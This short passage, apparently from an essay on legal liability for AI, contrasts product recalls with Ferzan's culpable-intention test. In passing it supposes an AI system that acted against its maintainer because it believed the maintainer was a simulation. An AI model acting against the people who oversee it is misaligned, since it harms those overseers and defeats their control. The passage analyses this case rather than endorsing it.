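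A product regulator would not need to know what the model believed. It can recall cars as defective if they brake at the wrong moment because a sensor misreads the road. Ferzan's test would be harder to apply to an AI person with the same record, because it requires a culpable intention. A court would have to decide whether the system really believed the maintainer was a simulation, relying mainly on the system's own written reasoning.
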